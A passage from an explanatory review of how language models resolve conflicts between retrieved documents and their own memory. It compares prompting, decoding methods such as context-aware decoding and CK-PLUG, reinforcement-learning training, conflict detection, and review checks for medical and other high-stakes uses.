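| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

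One question was which caucus the US politicians Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage it saw was true or false. With the "verify" prompt, it abstained when given the true passage and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when given the false one.

A model can't detect a coherent falsehood by checking whether the passage is relevant and consistent, and the instruction to answer from the passage discourages it from using what it knows. With true passages, almost all the correct answers that GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost became refusals. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because a passage can contain the right name without giving enough information to answer the question.

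To separate the effects of the prompt's two parts, Lai and Huang used 902 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. Telling five models to prioritize the passage over memory, without asking them to check it, raised their adoption of false answers to about 97%. The "verify" prompt lowered the rate to 79.2% for Llama, but only to 95.6% for o4-mini. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the instruction to prioritize the passage, although the prompts also differed in other wording. Models could answer at most 10% of the questions about these events from memory, so they had little reason to doubt a false passage.

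A third prompt worked better. It warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On the older events, all five models adopted fewer false answers, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers with false ones under the "verify" prompt, and the warning restored 546 of them. On the newer events, the warning cut o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 75.2% but also lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

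A prompt that favours memory suits these questions because they are about past events, whose facts seldom change. The same warning could do harm when the document is a new drug guideline and the model learned the old one in training, a case Lai and Huang didn't test.

#### Following the text and quoting it

Prompts can also make models follow a passage more closely. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, told six open models to follow the passage even if it contradicted their knowledge. On passages with swapped names, this raised the score for giving the passage's answer from 56.9 to 60.3. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes an older method that presents the document as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's view. The model is then asked what the text says rather than what is true, which is appropriate for a contract but not for a web page that may be wrong.

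Another common instruction is to quote the relevant sentence before answering. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that models could copy out a sentence almost equally well whether or not it contradicted their memory, so the quotation itself should be fairly reliable. It gives the user something to check, and may help a model that would otherwise overlook the document. But if the document contains an error, such as a misprinted dose, the model can quote that accurately too.

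### Context-aware decoding

An operator who can see the model's scores for each token can change them directly. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced context-aware decoding, in which the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the document and once without it. The difference between the two scores is the document's effect on that token. The method adds this difference again, multiplied by a number a:

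new score = with + a × (with − without) = (1 + a) × with − a × without

Suppose a model remembers that a museum closes on Tuesdays, but the museum's notice lists Monday as the closing day. The scores below are invented, with a = 1.

| | With the notice | Without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday (memory) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| Monday (notice) | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2 × 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.0 |

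If these are the only two candidates, Monday's probability rises from 38% to 95%. The formula doesn't account for whether the notice is correct, so a false notice with the same scores would get the same boost.

In terms of Bayes' rule, setting a to 1 counts a document twice if the model already gives it the right weight. In the earlier drug-dose example, a reliable document multiplied the odds of the dose it gave by 95. Counting it twice multiplies them by 95², or 9,025. The chance of the misprinted 300 mg then rises from 0.9% to 47%, which makes it the most likely answer, ahead of the remembered 20 mg at 42%. Context-aware decoding therefore makes sense for models that give documents too little weight, but most recent models follow documents readily.

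#### When the document agrees with memory

The method can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. If the model already knows the answer, that answer scores highly even without the document, and the formula subtracts that score. Lee, Park and Lim give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*. The passage contained "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model normally answered "Rashida Jones", but with context-aware decoding it answered "Zooey Rice", a phrase it would hardly have produced without the passage.

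Across six models, context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 on passages that contradicted what models usually remember, and lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary passages. It made 7.1% of the previously right answers on ordinary passages wrong. The contradicting passages were all false, so the 7.8-point gain means the models repeated more falsehoods. The gain is desirable only because it suggests the models would also accept more corrections.

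Lee, Park and Lim reduced the side effects by making two comparisons instead of one. The first replaces only the instruction, with one telling the model to ignore the passage, and the second replaces only the passage, with an unrelated one. Setting the strength of each comparison separately produced scores of 67.4 on contradicting passages and 75.5 on ordinary ones, and turned 3.7% of the right answers wrong. This takes 3.1 times the computation of ordinary decoding, compared with about 2 times for context-aware decoding, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). Lee, Park and Lim warn that a system should check passages from sources it doesn't control before using their method.

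Operators also have to choose a value for a in advance. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) notes that the original experiments used 1 for test sets full of conflicts and 0.5 for realistic ones. However, an operator rarely knows which kind of document will come next.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) adds a safeguard to context-aware decoding. With Llama 3.1 8B, the safeguard improved scores by 20.0 points where the context only restated the answer, 26.6 where it was a distraction and 3.6 where it was helpful. But it may also remove most of the benefit of context-aware decoding. In Lee, Park and Lim's comparison, their own method averaged 71.5 over both kinds of passage, 3.8 points more than the guarded version. That puts the guarded version at about 67.7, compared with 67.5 for ordinary decoding.

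### CK-PLUG

*Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CK-PLUG, a method that changes the scores only where it detects a possible conflict. CK-PLUG measures the model's uncertainty about the next token by entropy, H, which is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two tokens.

confidence gain = H(without the document) − H(with the document)

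In the museum example, the model gives Tuesday 98% without the notice, an entropy of 0.13 bits. With the notice, it splits 62% to 38%, an entropy of 0.96 bits. The confidence gain is −0.83, and a negative value triggers the second step:

new score = α × without + (1 − α) × (with − without)

The operator sets α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only memory counts, and Monday's share falls to 2%. At α = 0 only the notice's contribution counts, and Monday's share is 97%. At α = 0.5 the formula gives half the ordinary score, so the tokens keep their usual order, which explains why that setting performed much like the unmodified model.

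Bi and colleagues tested the setting on questions whose passages contained a false answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Setting | Gave the passage's false answer | Gave the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.9% | 34.1% |
| α = 0 (favour the document) | 63.5% | 7.3% |
| α = 1 (favour memory) | 22.5% | 57.6% |

Adjusting α clearly works, but this test gives only one of the two figures because none of its passages were correct. For ordinary retrieved documents, Bi and colleagues had the software set α from the two uncertainties. Accuracy rose in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task, and the average gain across all 16 was about 1.3 points. Setting α automatically therefore helps much less than its wide range of effects might suggest.

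CK-PLUG detects uncertainty, so it can miss a conflict between a model's memory and its source. Suppose a persuasive false page moves a model from 80% sure of Tuesday to 95% sure of Thursday. The model has become less uncertain, so CK-PLUG wouldn't intervene, even though this is when the user most needs it to.

Changing only the tokens that detection flags does protect the text, however. The share of Llama 3's answers that contained either candidate answer was 82.4% when Bi and colleagues changed only those tokens, but 53.8% when they applied α = 0 to every token. Even with detection, one of the published examples contains the garbled word "Dynastyczal".

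These methods adjust token scores, while JuICE adjusts attention heads. All of them need access to the model's internal numbers, and usually someone has to decide which source the model should follow.

### Training a model to resist or obey

Training can teach a model to make the choice itself. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards correct answers in three ways:

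1. The model answers a question with no passage.
2. It answers the same question with a passage, which may be right or wrong.
3. Training takes the answers from step 1 and scores them as if the model had given them with the passage in view. If the remembered answer is right and the passage has misled the model, the remembered answer becomes more likely the next time a passage contradicts it.

Only the third step is new. A model that nearly always follows its passages seldom gives its remembered answer when a passage contradicts it, so ordinary reinforcement learning has few such answers to reward. Lin and colleagues also cut the penalty for wrong remembered answers to as little as 1% of its normal size, so that the model doesn't stop answering from memory too soon.

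They compared several remedies on the same two kinds of passage. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of questions. Both columns count true answers, so higher is better.

| Method | Right passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| Astute RAG (prompting) | 69.7% | 10.1% |
| CK-PLUG (decoding) | 70.0% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 74.8% | 22.6% |
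| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |

Training helped much more than prompting or decoding, but the trained models had an advantage because only they had practised on similar questions. The CK-PLUG prompt also required an immediate answer, while the ordinary prompt let the model reason first.

Lin and colleagues report that Knowledgeable-R1 loses no accuracy when the context is right, which is true compared with an ordinary prompt. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 1.2 points lower when passages were right and 12.7 points higher when they were wrong, so it is the better choice if more than about 8% of passages are wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, that threshold is 21%. A hospital that uses well-maintained guidelines might fall below both thresholds, while a system that searches the open web could easily exceed both.

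The averages include many questions that the model couldn't answer from memory. On one set, Lin and colleagues separated the questions where only memory was right from those where only the passage was right. When only memory was right, Knowledgeable-R1 answered correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When only the passage was right, it answered correctly 69.1% of the time, compared with 72.2%. It rejected wrong passages much more often and still used correct ones almost as often, so it had become better at telling the two situations apart. On another set, the improvement was only 3.5 points when memory was right and 1.0 when the passage was right.

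The model may have partly learned how often passages are wrong. In the main experiment, half of the training passages were wrong, and the model then answered 43.9% of questions in one set correctly when given a wrong passage. That figure fell to 29.3% when 25% of the training passages were wrong, and to 17.3% when 1% were. Lin and colleagues argue that the model genuinely learns to tell reliable context from unreliable context, because even 17.3% is higher than the 14.3% from ordinary reinforcement learning. That three-point difference is only weak support for their claim. The altered passages in training and testing also came from the same collection, so the model may have learned to recognise their style.

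#### The opposite habit

*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to depend less on memory. The method generates responses that are faithful and unfaithful to the context, then trains the model to bring its internal representations of the faithful ones closer together and push those of the unfaithful ones away. This raised the rate at which the model used the context by 6.2% over the best alternative. That rate measures whether the model's answers agree with the context, not whether they are true, so the result isn't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' result.

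Training only on misleading passages carries the opposite risk of teaching a model to distrust all context, according to *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026). The paper's method therefore adds matched examples with correct context and with irrelevant context, so that training penalizes a model for ignoring everything. Mixing examples doesn't always work, though, and in Li and colleagues' experiment with users and documents, Qwen3-8B accepted fewer corrections after training on a mixture.

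### Making the conflict visible

Instead of settling a conflict silently, a system can measure it and pass the measurements to the model and the operator. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, do this with three signals:

- how closely the passage matches the question in topic
- how consistent the passage is factually
- how likely the model is to be able to answer from memory

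A small added network turns the signals into extra input for the model, which is otherwise unchanged and runs at 94% of its normal speed. On a set of conflicts built from Wikidata, the system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for a prompt. (F1 combines the share of conflicts found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) The conflict score correlated at 0.69 with human judgements on 300 questions.

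The effect of this on the answers is less clear. With Llama 3 8B, the rate at which a correct passage filled a gap in the model's knowledge rose from 42.4 to 69.2 on one set of questions. Ye and colleagues also report a 29.3-point drop in how often misleading passages override correct memories, but their results table, which marks lower values of this measure as better, shows it rising from 19.5 with a prompt to 61.9 with their system. The table may be mislabeled and the measure may actually be the rate of resistance, but then the improvement would be 42.4 points, not 29.3. Until they resolve this, the paper is evidence that their system helps models detect conflicts and use correct passages, but not that it helps them resist misleading ones.

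Based on their signals, Ye and colleagues also propose trusting memory, as a rule of thumb, when the score for answering from memory is above 0.7. Above that threshold, the model switched to the passage's answer only 4% of the time, compared with about 42% when the score was below 0.3. The rule would be risky for a fact that has changed since training, because a model can have high confidence in an outdated answer.

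### Letting a program follow the guideline

Some documents, such as clinical guidelines, contain a branching procedure that leads, for example, from a patient's test results to a treatment. A model that reads the guideline may still choose the wrong branch. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary program to choose the branch instead. In their system, MedDEx, a language model first reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of values. The program then calculates anything the guideline defines, such as the stage of a cancer, and follows the branches. Finally, the model writes a treatment plan using only the part of the guideline that the program selected.

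In the most informative test, the model and the program received the same patient data and each had to pick one of nine lung cancer treatment scenarios. The table shows how often their choices matched the plan clinicians had written.

| Who chose the scenario | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model with the guideline's own rules | 59.5% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
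| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% |
| Program | 79.9% |

Almost all of the program's advantage over the best prompt came from patients whose cancer had spread, for whom it scored 86.8% and the prompt 52.1%. For the other patients, the scores were 73.5% and 69.4%. Reasoning and examples didn't help the model, though ECR-Agent's staged checks did improve diagnosis, a task for which no written procedure leads to the answer.

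A program has no memory of typical cases, so it can't drift towards the usual treatment. But Lu and colleagues didn't establish that memory caused the model's errors. A small model could also make such errors because it loses track of the conditions in a list. All their models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and a leading model might close much of the gap.

The program also depends on what the model extracts from the record. If the model reads "no metastases" as "metastases", the program will follow the wrong branch. In a separate test, agreement fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage replaced the structured values and separate staging step. Even the full system got the exact stage right in only 18% to 32% of cases. The program will also follow an outdated guideline, so someone has to keep its rules up to date.

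### Checks for high-stakes use

Automatic checks on an answer can catch some errors, but they often check less than they appear to. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a system built to answer questions about diabetes. The system rejects any claim without a citation to the guideline, requires every threshold to match the source exactly, and declines to answer if it finds too little evidence. In a test with 30 questions, 19 answers were fully correct, 10 were incomplete and one was wrong.

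In the paper's own demonstration, a man has a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. ClinicBot calls this prediabetes and cites the guideline's range of 100 to 125, but 130 is above that range and high enough to suggest diabetes. The check confirmed only that ClinicBot had copied the range correctly, not that it had applied it correctly.

A more direct safeguard is to compare what the model answers with and without the document:

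1. Ask the question with no document, in a new conversation, so that the model's first answer can't influence the second.
2. Ask it again with the document.
3. Compare the facts that determine the decision, such as the dose or the deadline, rather than the wording.
4. If they differ, show the user both answers next to the relevant passage, with its source and date.
5. If a mistake could do serious harm, have a qualified person decide before anyone acts on the answer.

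Step 4 might produce a message such as "The label gives 30 mg. Without the label, the model answered 20 mg." This doesn't require the model to detect or report the conflict, which models often fail to do.

To estimate how much work this creates, suppose memory is right on 80% of 1,000 questions, the documents are right on 95%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 760 questions, only the document on 190, only memory on 40, and neither on 10. The comparison flags at least 230 answers. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they catch the 40 document errors where memory is right, along with any of the last 10 where the two wrong answers differ. But the document is right in most flagged cases, so it is better to reserve review for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

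The comparison doesn't work for facts that exist only in the document, such as a clause in a private contract or a patient's latest test result, because the model has no memory of them. In these cases, a tester can check whether the model is using the fact that the answer depends on by changing it and asking again.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems when the document and the training data are equally old. If a search had supplied the 2014 review behind Mistral 24B's outdated advice on probiotics, the two answers would have matched, and comparing them would not have revealed the problem.
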